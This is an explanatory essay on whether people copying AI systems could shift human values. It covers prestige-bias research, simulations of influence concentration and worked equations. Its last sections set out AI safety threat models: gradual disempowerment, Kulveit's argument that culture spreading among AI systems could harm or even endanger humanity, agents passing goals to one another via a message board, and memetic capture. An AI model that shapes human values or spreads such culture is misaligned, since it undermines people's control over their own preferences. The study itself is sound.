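# Human value drift when people copy AI: cultural evolution, the evidence, and what it means for alignment

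## How values pass between people and why the prestigious are copied

Human value drift is a lasting change in what a population values, whatever its cause and whether or not it is an improvement. Children commonly grow up to rank obedience, pleasure or security differently from their parents, and after a few generations a society can value quite different things. Much of this happens because people learn what to value from others and copy some people more than others.

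People now learn from AI systems, which answer questions, give advice and in some fields outperform every human expert. If people came to admire and copy these systems as they copy admired people, human values might change. That would matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human preferences or values, because the systems would be helping to shape the preferences they are meant to follow. Most of the concepts needed to think about this come from the study of cultural evolution.

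### Culture as a second inheritance

Dual-inheritance theory holds that people inherit genes from their parents and culture from anyone they learn from. Its mathematics goes back to 1973, when the Stanford geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published the first formal models of cultural transmission. According to *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024), public claims that genes determine intelligence prompted them to work out how much relatives resemble one another because of culture. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the human ecologist Peter Richerson later added psychology to the models, including the idea that learners are selective about what and whom they copy.

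In this theory, culture is any information that people acquire from one another and that might affect their behaviour. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* lists laws, gossip, scientific theories and feeding habits among the examples. A cultural variant is one version of a belief, practice, skill or value. For example, some parents in a town punish a child who lies and others talk it over, and that difference is variation. Young parents pick up a method from their own parents, from friends or from a book, which is transmission. If more people adopt one method than the others, because it seems to work or because respected families use it, that is selection. Variants also become more or less common by chance. Biologists call this "drift", a narrower meaning than the word has in "value drift".

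The theory allows cultural variants to behave differently from genes. A learner can blend two people's habits into a third, drop a belief at forty, or learn from someone unrelated. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's distinction between routes of transmission covers learning from unrelated people as well as from parents. Vertical transmission runs from parents to children, oblique transmission from other adults to the young, and horizontal transmission between friends, siblings and others of similar age. *COVID-19 vaccination attitudes and uptake* (2024) applies this distinction to attitudes and values.

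Whom children learn from varies with age and place. In many societies, children learn from their parents when small and from peers and other adults as they grow, according to *The life history of learning* (2019). Among the Aka, hunter-gatherers of central Africa, parents remain the main source until about the age of twelve, while the children of neighbouring farmers turn to others much earlier. *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge* recorded who taught children what in southern Ethiopia, based on two hours of observation per child. Nyangatom children, who grow up among herders with a strict age hierarchy, learned more from parents and other adults than children of the more egalitarian Koygu did. These differences affect how fast a culture changes, because a parent passes a variant to a few children once in a generation, whereas an unrelated teacher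 can pass it to hundreds in a year. A chatbot has no age or kin, but its reach is most like that teacher's.

### Four biases in learning

Learners rarely copy at random, and researchers classify their biases by what triggers them. Content bias is a preference for certain kinds of information, whoever offers it. For example, a story about food poisoning at a local restaurant will spread faster than one about a decent meal. Researchers study this bias with transmission chains, in which each participant learns from the one before. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) report in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* that negative information outlasts positive information in these chains, and social information outlasts other kinds. Large language models show many of the same biases when they summarise the same stories.

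Conformity means disproportionately copying whatever is most common. If seven in ten people in an office take the stairs, a newcomer who copies a colleague at random has a 70 per cent chance of taking them too, while a conformist has a higher chance. Derex and colleagues note that some participants in experiments do not conform at all, and that people generally conform less than would benefit them most.

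Success bias is the tendency to copy people who visibly do well at the task itself, as when a gardener plants the tomato variety of the neighbour with the heaviest crop. Prestige bias is the tendency to copy people whom others respect, attend to or copy. For example, a first-year student who cannot yet tell good chemistry from bad may choose which lecturer to copy by seeing whom older students crowd around after class.

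### Why prestige evolved

Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White offered the standard explanation of this second-hand judgment. *The evolution of prestige* (2001) distinguishes prestige, or freely given deference, from dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it. Dominance is common among social animals. Henrich and Gil-White argue that prestige arose in humans because humans depend so heavily on learning from one another. People defer to those with useful skills in return for the chance to learn from them.

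*The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, 2015) sets out the argument in three evolutionary steps. First, as our ancestors became better at learning from others, natural selection favoured those who ranked their potential teachers and chose well. Second, the best teachers attracted more learners than they could take on, so learners competed for access by offering help, gifts, praise and deference in conversation. Third, newcomers could use this visible pattern as a guide, so someone who couldn't judge a hunter's skill could still see whom the other young hunters followed.

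The argument depends on skill being hard to judge directly. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, give the example of hunting large game that is widely scattered. A hunter's returns depend on much besides skill, so an observer learns little about it from a few days of watching. Other people's attention is a quicker guide to skill, and it is harder to fake than a confident manner.

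A learner who has found the right person to copy still does not know which of that person's habits matter. Henrich and colleagues imagine a girl watching the best hunter in her community. He leaves early, eats a lot of carrots, says a prayer before he shoots, puts charcoal on his face and adds a third feather to his arrows. She cannot tell which of these habits help him hunt, so she copies most or all of them. The theory therefore predicts that people copy many habits together from those they prefer to learn from, including useless ones. This could explain how admiring someone's skill leads people to copy their values, but whether prestige carries over from one domain to another is an empirical question, and the theory's supporters have not been consistent about it.

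Field evidence for the theory is mixed. Jiménez and Mesoudi report that among the Hadza of Tanzania, a man's reputation as a hunter correlated with his aim, his strength with a bow and his knowledge of animal calls, but not with his eyesight. Among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, one team found that good hunters were respected but had no extra influence when the village settled disputes. Another team found no link between prestige and knowledge of medicinal plants. Part of the problem is how prestige was measured, since the plant study asked villagers to name "important" men and they mostly named office-holders.

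### The quiz experiment

Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, tested the core of the theory in an online quiz, with 269 participants at the start and 225 at the end. Participants played in groups of up to ten. Each question had two possible answers, and a player could either choose one or press "Ask Someone Else" to copy another player's answer. A player's prestige was the number of times others had copied that player in the first 40 questions, and the experimenters did not invent or manipulate this number.

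The three conditions differed in what information players could see. In one, players who copied in the first round saw only random ID numbers, so being copied was no sign of knowledge. In the other two, they saw scores, and the most copied players did tend to know more. For the remaining 60 questions, anyone who wanted to copy had to choose between two cues.

| | Control | Prestige | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
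| Cue in the first round | Random ID | Score | Score |
| Choice of cues in the second round | ID or times copied | ID or times copied | Score or times copied |
| Estimated chance of choosing "times copied" (89% interval) | 83% (45–97%) | 96% (79–99%) | 3% (under 1–14%) |
| Second-round questions on which players copied | 9% | 13.5% | 15% |
| Mean quiz score | 66.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |

Brand and colleagues found that people relied on prestige when it signalled success and they could not see success itself. When people could see actual scores, they almost entirely ignored prestige. Once they had asked to see how often others had been copied, they chose the most copied player's answer an estimated 98 per cent of the time (converted from the reported log-odds).

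The control condition, where popularity meant nothing, does not fit the theory neatly. The central estimate still leans towards popularity, although its interval includes an even split and Brand and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence of a preference. Similarly, participants in an earlier experiment with virtual arrowheads, which both Brand and colleagues and Jiménez and Mesoudi discuss, used prestige as readily as scores, even though the prestige figures had no connection with success. So people may be less discerning about prestige than the quiz suggests.

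Copying also did not reliably raise average scores. Sixty-eight players never copied anyone. The three best players were in control groups, where nobody could see how good they were, and others copied them two, three and five times. Five people were copied more than 40 times each, and 91 were never copied.

A quiz also has right answers. In the two conditions where prestige tracked knowledge, it did so because someone had earlier seen a score. Most questions of value have no score. The theory implies that people should then rely more on prestige, but without the scores that kept prestige tied to knowledge in the quiz.

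### What values are and how fast they change

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the most widely used account of values. His *Basic Human Values* defines them as desirable goals that hold across situations, serve as guiding principles and differ in importance. Caring about equality is a value in this sense, whereas an opinion about one tax is an attitude. Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values and arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values have similar motives and opposite values conflict.

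Two pairs of opposites summarise the circle. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is the opposite of conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Self-enhancement (achievement and power) is the opposite of self-transcendence, which combines benevolence towards people one is close to with universalism, a concern for all people and for nature. Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Samples from 67 nations fit this structure, and Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere feel the conflict within each pair. People differ in how they rank the values. Researchers studying value drift can use the circle to measure the direction in which values change.

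A person's long-run ranking of values changes slowly. Children first adopt the preferences of those around them, and the ranking becomes more stable in adolescence. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) found that values continue to change in adulthood, contrary to what many scholars have assumed. They used two German surveys, one following 1,209 peace activists and sympathisers over 18 years and the other covering 19,566 members of the general population over 26. All four groups of values kept changing up to the age of 40, though more slowly than in youth. Self-transcendence and conservation rose with age, and self-enhancement fell. Researchers would have to distinguish any effect of AI from these changes.

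*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (2022), a twelve-year Dutch study, cites three causes that Schwartz gives for value change in adults, which do not include copying an admired source: upheavals such as war or economic crisis, physical ageing, and life events such as marriage or retirement.

Value priorities in a given judgment are far more changeable. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) gives the example of someone who is offered a better-paid job in another city while their partner wants to stay. How much weight the person gives to career against the relationship depends on what has recently been brought to mind, and it can shift without any change in what they care about over the years. Schwartz also uses "value priorities" for the long-run ranking, but Rahman and colleagues' narrower sense is more useful because it distinguishes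 passing shifts from lasting ones. Drift in a population means a change in the long-run ranking, either because adults revise theirs or because young people form different ones.

### Machine culture

Richerson and Boyd defined culture as information that people acquire "from other members of their species". Taken literally, that excludes anything learned from a machine. In *Machine culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, including Henrich, instead refer to information acquired from other "individuals", and argue that machines now take part in all three processes of cultural evolution.

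Their clearest case of variation is AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. It had improved by playing against itself, and in the second game it made a move that it estimated a human had a one in 10,000 chance of playing. The quality of professional players' decisions had barely risen since 1950, but it climbed steeply after AlphaGo, partly because players adopted the program's moves and partly because they began to find moves that neither humans nor AlphaGo had played before.

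Chatbots are the main example of machines transmitting culture. A book also stores culture, but a chatbot can reply, explain and adapt to the pupil, so Brinkmann and colleagues describe chatbots as cultural models in their own right. Chatbots may also pass on the biases in the human text they learned from. Machines also take part in selection. Recommendation algorithms determine which posts and people a user sees, often by popularity, which is a mechanical counterpart of prestige bias. The "who to follow" feature on the social network X, for example, mostly benefited accounts that were already popular. People in turn select among machines by choosing which to use and by rating their answers during training.

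Brinkmann and colleagues call their predictions about these effects tentative conjectures, and their framework is more useful for identifying where to look for effects than for estimating their size. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adopts the same division into generation, transmission and selection. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans also build on the framework in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), but they warn against modelling AI systems as humanlike minds and prefer to treat them as a new cultural and social technology. Their caution is fair for anyone applying the theory of prestige to AI, because the theory describes instincts that evolved for choosing among human teachers, and a chatbot may not trigger them.

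Go also shows how much further the argument has to run before it reaches values. The players copied a machine whose superiority they could see on the scoreboard, and what they took from it was technique. For AI to cause value drift through copying, four things must all be true:

1. People copy AI. They adopt its judgments and ways of thinking as their own, which is more than using it as they would a calculator.
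2. The copying reaches values. A player can borrow a program's opening moves and go on caring about exactly the same things as before.
3. The change lasts and spreads. A shift in value priorities that has faded by the next decision leaves the population where it was, and so does a permanent change in a handful of people.
4. The change has a direction. If AI moves one person towards tradition and the next towards novelty, the two shifts can cancel out across the population.

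## Models of what happens when many people copy the same source

If people copy AI and the copying affects their values, how far and in which direction a population's values would move depends on how individual acts of copying add up. Researchers have modeled this with equations and simulations of people copying other people. None of the published work below includes an AI system, but much of it deals with the situation AI may create, in which many learners copy very few sources.

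### Traits that spread because of who holds them

Boyd and Richerson gave the basic account in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Egozi and Ram (2024), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, illustrate it with table tennis. A beginner can try several ways of holding the bat and keep the best, which is direct bias, or she can copy the grip of whoever scored the most points, which is indirect bias. With indirect bias, she judges a person by one characteristic and copies another. Success bias and prestige bias are both forms of indirect bias.

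In the equations, each person j has some amount A_j of the admired characteristic, and learners have an ideal amount, Â. The weight they give to person j is

β(A_j) = b · exp(−(A_j − Â)² / 2J)

Here b only scales the weights, and J sets how quickly admiration falls off with distance from the ideal. With J = 1, a person one unit from the ideal gets 61 per cent of the weight of a person who matches it, and a person two units away gets 14 per cent. Dividing each weight by the total gives that person's share of influence. Boyd and Richerson's learners blend everyone's traits in these proportions, whereas Egozi and Ram's learners each pick one person, with probability equal to that person's share.

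*Model 4*, part of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, follows a trait through a population in the simplest case. People with trait A have a payoff of 1 + s, people with trait B have a payoff of 1, and learners choose whom to copy in proportion to payoff. If a share p of one generation has A, the share in the next is

p' = p(1 + s) / (1 + sp)

The odds of having A therefore grow by a factor of 1 + s each generation. With s = 0.1, A rises from 1 per cent to half the population in about 48 generations, and to 99 per cent in another 48.

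The tutorial then adds a second trait, X or Y, which has no effect on payoffs. Learners copy both traits from the same person. At the start, 95 per cent of those with A also have X, and 95 per cent of those with B have Y. X spreads from about 6 per cent of the population to about 95 per cent. The tutorial compares this "hitch-hiking" to fans copying a footballer's tattoos. If X has no link with A at the start, its frequency only drifts at random. The model also formalises the idea that people who admire an AI system's skill might pick up its values.

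A harmful habit, X, can spread the same way when people copy it along with a useful skill, A. If X harms its holders less than A helps them, people with both do better than people with neither, and the pair spreads. But people who have A without X do better still, and in time they displace the others. The harm lasts longest when nobody offers the skill without the habit.

One experiment suggests that people copy experts' opinions even on topics outside their expertise. Richerson and Boyd describe it in *Not by Genes Alone* (2004), excerpted in Overcoming Bias' *Hail Richerson & Boyd*. Participants gave their opinions on student activism after hearing from an expert on activism, an expert on the Ming dynasty, or nobody. They were as likely to adopt the Ming expert's opinion as the activism expert's.

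### The runaway case

So far the learners' ideal has stayed fixed, but Boyd and Richerson also considered what happens when people copy the ideal along with the trait. The footballer's fans, for example, might copy his taste for tattoos as well as the tattoos. People who like tattoos then choose heavily tattooed people to copy, and acquire both more tattoos and a stronger taste for them. The next learners look for someone with even more tattoos. Biologists have a similar explanation for the peacock's tail, in which offspring inherit both the long tail and the preference for it.

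A simplified version of the equations shows when the trait keeps escalating. Let T be the average amount of the trait and D the average amount that people desire, with D above T. Learners favour people close to their ideal, so T rises each round in proportion to V(D − T), where V is the variance of the trait. They copy desires from the same people, so D rises in proportion to C(D − T), where C is the covariance of trait and desire. If C is larger than V, D rises faster than T and the gap grows. In the tattoo example, this happens when people with one more tattoo than average desire, on average, a number more than one above D. If C is smaller than V, T catches up with D and the process stops.

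Indirect bias can have large effects even without a runaway. Richerson and Boyd use it to explain part of the fall in birth rates in modern societies. People who postpone having children to study and build a career are more likely to reach prestigious positions, where more people copy them. The beliefs that helped them get there then spread, and families get smaller. The Amish and Hutterites are prosperous but still have large families, which Richerson and Boyd attribute to customs that block this kind of influence. The explanation is plausible, though other differences between these groups and their neighbours could matter too. This literature would call the preference for small families "maladaptive" because it leaves people with fewer descendants, even though they may be content with the result.

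*Evolutionary Thinking in Microeconomic Models* (Bell, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a market in which some traders buy and sell according to an asset's underlying value and others speculate. When speculators follow price trends accurately, the price stays near the underlying value or cycles around it. When they instead copy investors whose assets have risen above that value, their buying raises the price further, which makes those investors look even more successful. A market full of optimists can then be stable if enough traders were optimistic at the start and other markets offer only small gains. Bell did not test the model against market data.

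### When being copied attracts more copying

Egozi and Ram's own contribution was to add popularity to indirect bias. In their mathematical model, learners choose one after another, and each can see how many earlier learners chose each person. Person j's influence on the next learner is proportional to

α · β(A_j) + (1 − α) · K_j

where K_j is the number of learners who have already chosen j, and α is the weight on success. At α = 1, learners look only at success. As α approaches zero, they look almost entirely at popularity.

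This works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each person. Whenever someone draws a ball, they put it back with another of the same colour. A colour that comes up early by luck is therefore more likely to come up again, and each further draw raises its chances more.

If everyone uses the same α, the average number of learners a person attracts depends only on their success, not their popularity. But popularity greatly increases the variation around that average, so a mediocre person might attract many learners in one run of the simulation and none in the next.

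Egozi and Ram measure this with the effective population size. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, define it as the size of an idealised population, in which everyone copies at random, that would show the same amount of random drift. For N people,

N_e = αN + (1 − α)

If 1,000 people give success a weight of only 0.01, chance affects their culture as much as it would affect the culture of 11 people who copy at random.

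The table shows the probability, from Egozi and Ram's formula, that a trait held by one person in 1,000 eventually takes over. The better trait has a 0.5 per cent advantage in attracting learners, as in one of their simulations. The last column uses the same formula with an equal disadvantage.

| Weight on success (α) | Effective population size | Better trait takes over | Worse trait takes over |
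|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 0.1 | 101 | 1 in 630 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 1,060 |

A new trait that neither helps nor harms has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over. Strong prestige bias brings the chances of both helpful and harmful traits close to that figure, because differences in success no longer weed out the harmful ones. A harmful trait can also "piggyback" on one influential person. When a trait does take over, it does so faster under strong prestige bias. If conditions alternate and favour the new trait for only 20 generations in every 100, strong prestige bias raises its chances, because the trait can take over before conditions turn against it.

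The same mechanism can remove harmful traditions. Egozi and Ram cite research on child marriage and domestic violence, where a change in the behaviour of widely observed people might spread to others. They note that such people could equally start a harmful tradition. Henrich and colleagues also argue that prestige can foster cooperation.

Following the crowd also helps individual learners. Egozi and Ram simulated 200 learners and let each one choose the weight that would minimise its own error. Those who chose later relied more on popularity, and the error fell to about 0.05, compared with more than 0.74 when the weight was fixed.

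Two assumptions limit how far this result applies to AI. Everyone's popularity returns to zero in each generation, whereas a well-known AI system would keep its reputation. The learners also never find anything out for themselves, so they cannot correct a bad choice that way. The result still bears on the direction of value drift, because prestige bias by itself favours no particular value. It makes large changes more likely and leaves more of their content to chance.

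### Status and attention

People may judge someone's prestige by that person's own features, such as a job title, a confident manner or visible generosity, or by how others treat them, such as how many people listen to or copy them. Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024), in *Formalising prestige bias*, call these first-order and second-order cues. For a chatbot, fluent prose would be a first-order cue and a huge number of users a second-order one.

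Nakata and colleagues simulated 100 agents who each held one of two traits, neither better than the other. In every step, each agent chose someone to copy and then had a small chance of switching traits. In the first-order version, prestige was fixed at 10 for ten agents and 1 for the rest. In the second-order version, everyone started with a prestige of 1, and each agent's prestige then depended on how often others had chosen them. The setting ξ controlled how strongly prestige affected the choice. Nakata and colleagues ran each combination 100 times for 1,000 steps.

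When random switching was rare (0.05 per cent per step), one trait soon spread to nearly everyone in both versions, and occasionally the other replaced it. When switching was more common (1 per cent), the traits kept fluctuating in the version with fixed status, and neither became dominant. With second-order cues, one trait still came to dominate, but the dominant trait changed often and abruptly. At the strongest setting, between 80 and 100 per cent of the population sometimes changed traits in a single step.

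Nakata and colleagues attribute the difference to inequality. Ten equally prestigious agents dilute one another's influence, so a change by one of them has little effect. If most agents copy the same one, its random switches spread to the rest. They compare this to trends on social media, where influencers are powerful and people don't much mind which trend they follow. By the same reasoning, a heavily used AI system could quickly change opinions that people hold lightly, while values that people seldom change would follow a pattern closer to the runs with rare switching.

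In the second-order version, prestige ended up on a single agent and stayed there, which Nakata and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for people. It might be more realistic for a dominant AI system, but only if competitors did not draw users away.

Neither trait was better than the other, so the simulation could not show a harmful trait outcompeting a better one. Nakata and colleagues argue from earlier work that this may happen when prestige is no longer linked to success. For example, in a mathematical model by Yasuo Ihara, seeking prestige lowered the number of children people had, but the behaviour spread because others copied the prestigious. These earlier models take the link between prestige and success as given, so they do not explain how a population loses it.

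### How strongly people follow one another's deference

How concentrated influence becomes depends on how steeply people respond to prestige. Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, measured this response and simulated its consequences. Their simulation placed 400 individuals at random on a surface. In each step an individual either invented a new belief or copied someone's, and the weight on person j was

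(1 + P_j)^s · e^(−dD)

P_j is j's prestige, meaning how often others have recently deferred to j. D is the distance between the two people, which can also stand for kinship or anything else that limits influence, and d is the penalty for distance. The exponent s is prestige sensitivity. At s = 1, weight is proportional to prestige. Above 1, each additional unit of prestige adds more weight than the one before.

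With no distance penalty, influence was fairly equal at low sensitivity but highly unequal once sensitivity exceeded about 1.25. At 1.5 and above, the whole population deferred to one individual. Adding a distance penalty reduced this inequality, but had far less effect than sensitivity.

To find the human value of s, Morgan and colleagues recruited 800 people online and put them in groups of ten. Participants saw 80 blue and yellow dots for one second and judged which colour was more common. After ten rounds alone, they played 40 rounds in which they made a judgment and then had to choose a group member to copy. A table showed how often others had copied each member and how accurate each had been in the last one, three, five or ten rounds, depending on the group.

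The estimated sensitivity to prestige was 2.76 (95% interval 2.61 to 2.91), well above the level at which one individual took over the simulation. At that value, a person who has been copied twice as often as another gets almost seven times the weight from prestige. Influence was less concentrated in the real groups than in the simulation because participants also responded to accuracy. The average Gini coefficient was 0.47, on a scale from 0 (everyone has equal influence) to 1 (one person has all of it). A separate simulation, in which sensitivity evolved over 5,000 generations, produced values around 3. Morgan and colleagues conclude that strong deference to prestige is usually worth its risks because it leads people to good information.

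That benefit depended on how many rounds of accuracy participants could see. When they saw ten rounds, they gave prestige 0.40 times as much weight as accuracy, and prestige was a good guide to skill. When they saw only one, they gave prestige 3.35 times as much weight as accuracy, and it was a weak guide, with several poor players becoming popular. Questions of value have no score, so they are closer to the one-round case.

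The experiment still gives only an upper limit on how freely people defer, because participants could not decline to copy. Real groups also limit how much prestige their members gain. Among the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa, people insult the meat that a successful hunter brings home, and Aché hunters in Paraguay leave their kills outside the camp for others to find. People might develop similar habits towards AI.

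### A worked example with AI

A few sums show how these ideas could apply to AI. They are an illustration, not a published result, and the rates are invented.

Suppose that a share p of people hold some value and that an AI system expresses it in a fraction a of its answers. In each round, a fraction m of people's learning comes from the AI and the rest from other people, whom they copy at random. The share in the next round is

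p' = (1 − m)p + ma

Subtracting both sides from a gives a − p' = (1 − m)(a − p), so the gap between people and AI shrinks by a fraction m each round. If p starts at 0.6, a is 0.9 and m is 0.02, the share rises only to 0.606 in the first round, but the gap halves in about 34 rounds. At m = 0.1, it halves in about 7. Thirty-four rounds would take a working lifetime if people revised the value every year, and many centuries if it changed only between generations.

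Developers also retrain AI systems on what people say and prefer. If each round of retraining moves the AI a fraction k of the way towards people, then

a' = (1 − k)a + kp

The gap now shrinks by a fraction k + m each round. The quantity kp + ma stays the same throughout, so when people and AI finally agree, both are at

(kp + ma) / (k + m)

with p and a at their starting values.

| Rate at which people copy AI (m) | Rate at which developers retrain AI (k) | Where both settle | Share of the gap that people close |
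|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.66 | One fifth |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 | Half |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.84 | Four fifths |

In all three rows the gap halves in about 7 rounds, and the AI and people end in complete agreement. Someone who checked only whether the AI matched people's values at the end could not tell the rows apart. To see whose values had changed, they would need a record of what people valued at the start.

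These figures assume that nothing else steers the AI. If developers also push it towards a fixed value of their own, however slightly, people and AI both end up at that value. Retraining the AI towards people's values only delays this.

### The effective number of cultural models

The share of learning that comes from AI also affects how many independent sources a culture has. Deffner and colleagues show that the effective population size falls as influence becomes more unequal. If only R people in each generation pass on a trait, the effective size is R, however large the population is, so it is 1 if everyone learns from the same person.

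The same reasoning applies when a fraction m of learners copy one AI system that tells everyone the same thing, and the others each copy a random person out of N. Two learners have the same source if both copied the AI, with probability m², or if both happened to copy the same person, with probability (1 − m)²/N. The effective number of cultural models is one divided by the total:

1 / (m² + (1 − m)²/N)

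When N is large, the second term is close to zero and the effective number is about 1/m². That is about 2,500 at m = 0.02, 100 at m = 0.1, and 4 at m = 0.5. These figures are practically the same for a country of ten million and a world of eight billion. If five AI systems shared the learners equally, the figures would be five times as high, but only if the systems gave different answers.

An effective number of 100 measures how exposed the culture is to the quirks of a single source. More than 100 people can still influence others, since at m = 0.1 nine learners in ten still copy other people. The effective number also affects variety. When no variant has an advantage, the diversity a population can sustain is proportional to its effective size multiplied by its rate of innovation, according to *Cultural Transmission on the Taskscape*. Deffner and colleagues compare a stable population of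 500 with one of 1,000 that had shrunk to 10 people ten generations earlier. The population of 1,000 has an effective size of only about 92. With innovation in a tenth of learning events, it would have about 41 variants, compared with 223 in the population of 500.

Deffner and colleagues also found conditions that preserve variety. When people learn mainly within local clusters, the effective population size can exceed the actual number of people, because rare variants survive among neighbours. Even a little contact between separate populations keeps diversity high. The effect of one widely used AI system would therefore depend partly on how much people continued to learn from those around them.

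### What the sums leave out

In the worked example, people absorb whatever values the AI expresses. In reality, family, religion and experience also stabilize people's values. Suppose that these pull people back towards the original 0.6 at a rate of 0.08 per round, while an AI that nobody retrains pulls them towards 0.9 at a rate of 0.02. The population then settles at 0.66, even if the AI's influence continues indefinitely.

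The example also ignores selection on content. Some values are easier to live by, remember or defend than others. If people are 5 per cent less likely to copy someone who holds the value than someone who does not, and m is 0.02, the share settles at about 0.34, well below its starting point, even though the AI expresses the value nine times in ten.

Finally, an AI system may answer different people differently. If it agrees with each user, copying it does not change anyone's values. If it expresses the value 90 per cent of the time to half the population and 30 per cent of the time to the other half, the overall share stays at 0.6 while the two halves diverge. The effective number of cultural models would also be higher than 1/m², because two people who copied the same system might have learned different things.

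## The view that machine-made culture will turn against human interests

Some AI safety researchers argue that AI would push value drift in a particular direction, which prestige bias alone does not do. In their view, culture has stayed roughly compatible with human welfare because it could spread only through people, and that may change once AI systems make and spread most culture.

### Culture that no longer depends on people

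In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power. People influence these systems partly through explicit choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, and partly because the systems depend on their participation. A state funded by workers' taxes, for example, does badly if its workers are sick. If AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and losses in one area can cause losses in another.

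Culture has depended on human memory, attention and survival. In *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, gives the example of cake recipes, which are never millions of words long, because nobody could pass them on, and never kill the cook. But this dependence has never guaranteed good ideas. One reader of the essay pointed out that toxic immortality elixirs survived in China for centuries, while handwashing caught on only recently. The economist Robin Hanson argues that modern culture is drifting in harmful directions even without AI.

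Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to change both what spreads and how fast. A cultural variant could spread because AI systems reproduce it, whether or not it suits people. AI systems could also produce and test variants too quickly for societies to learn which ones to resist. *Cognition spaces* (2026) similarly warns that ideas copied by machines are no longer closely aligned with human interests.

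Kulveit's first example, a harmless one, began in May 2024, when Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, based on an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue. Cooks would not have settled on this recipe by themselves. AI systems can also pass ideas to each other more directly. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) describes reports of AI agents picking up information and goals that earlier agents had left on a message board.

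### The Xhosa argument

Kulveit's main example is a prophecy from southern Africa. In 1856, during a cattle epidemic, a young Xhosa woman named Nongqawuse had a vision that if the Xhosa killed all their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise from the dead, bring better cattle and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle. A year later, about 40,000 people had starved, and the survivors had to ask the colonists for help. Nobody seems to believe the prophecy today, and Kulveit's explanation is that it disappeared along with the community it destroyed.

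He compares this to a trade-off in the evolution of disease. A pathogen that multiplies faster is often more infectious, but it may also kill its host before it can spread far. A simple formula shows how the same trade-off could apply to beliefs. Suppose that a belief ruins its holders at a rate v, and that holders abandon it for other reasons at a rate r. More extreme beliefs also attract converts faster, at a rate c√v per holder, where c is a constant. Since people hold the belief for an average time of 1/(v + r), each holder converts

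c√v / (v + r)

people. This number is highest when v equals r. If r is 0.1 per year, each holder makes about 1.6c converts at v = 0.1, but only about 0.9c at v = 0.01 or v = 1. Moderately harmful beliefs can therefore last, while the most harmful ones die out. Kulveit adds that the worst ideologies to survive have mostly directed their harm at outsiders.

The limit does not hold when a pathogen has another main host. If a virus spreads mostly among bats and only occasionally infects people, killing those people hardly affects its spread. Similarly, if a belief spread mostly among AI systems, v would stand for harm to AI systems, and harm to people would drop out of the formula. Kulveit concludes that such a culture could be arbitrarily bad for people and could even promote human extinction.

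He considers mass self-destruction less likely than beliefs that persuade people to devote a lot of resources to spreading those beliefs through AI. But a belief that depends on people's money would spread less well if it ruined them, so the old limit would partly return.

The Xhosa also survived and, as one reader noted, now number more than nine million. Those who lived through the famine had seen the prophecy fail. People can reject a belief because it visibly harms those who hold it, even if an AI system produced the belief. This check works less well when the harm is slow, or when everyone adopts the belief at once, leaving nobody to compare them with.

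### Why wealth and votes might not protect people

Kulveit argues that economic and political power cannot protect people whose preferences have been captured, because they will use that power to get what they now want. As an example, he writes that "if the Xhosa had voted, they would have voted to kill the cattle."

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that even if AI produces most culture, people with money will still choose what to consume. Those who fall for exploitative content will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy the people who flourish. In cultural evolution terms, success bias and prestige bias would protect human values. Davidson grants that this argument is not decisive, and that an ideology favouring human extinction could spread more easily once its supporters no longer had to survive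 to produce culture.

Kulveit replies that economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, but culture largely creates them. He claims that anonymous social media accounts in India and Pakistan influence Elon Musk's opinions, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them. Davidson answers that people will own the AI systems that produce culture, and that Musk remains exceptionally productive whatever he reads. Another reply points out that people already make clickbait for money, so human ownership may not help much.

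Davidson's safeguard works only while people can recognise a bad life. They will recognise starvation, but their idea of success could change. If the most admired people were those who had handed their wealth to AI systems, copying them would speed up the drift. Boyd and Richerson describe a similar runaway case, in which people copy an ideal along with a trait.

### Memetic capture

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) extends the argument by claiming that people notice when they lose a job, but if AI changes their preferences, they may notice only that they want something new. Sahoo defines memetic capture as a process in which AI gradually displaces people from making, choosing, passing on and arguing about culture. In the end, culture no longer mainly serves human flourishing, and people cannot recognise what has happened.

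Sahoo describes three kinds of displacement. AI can make stories, music and analysis more cheaply than people can and tailor them to each user. Algorithms can decide which of these works reach people. AI companions, therapists and mentors can replace the people someone would otherwise work out their values with. Sahoo considers this last the most profound because it cuts the link between culture and human experience.

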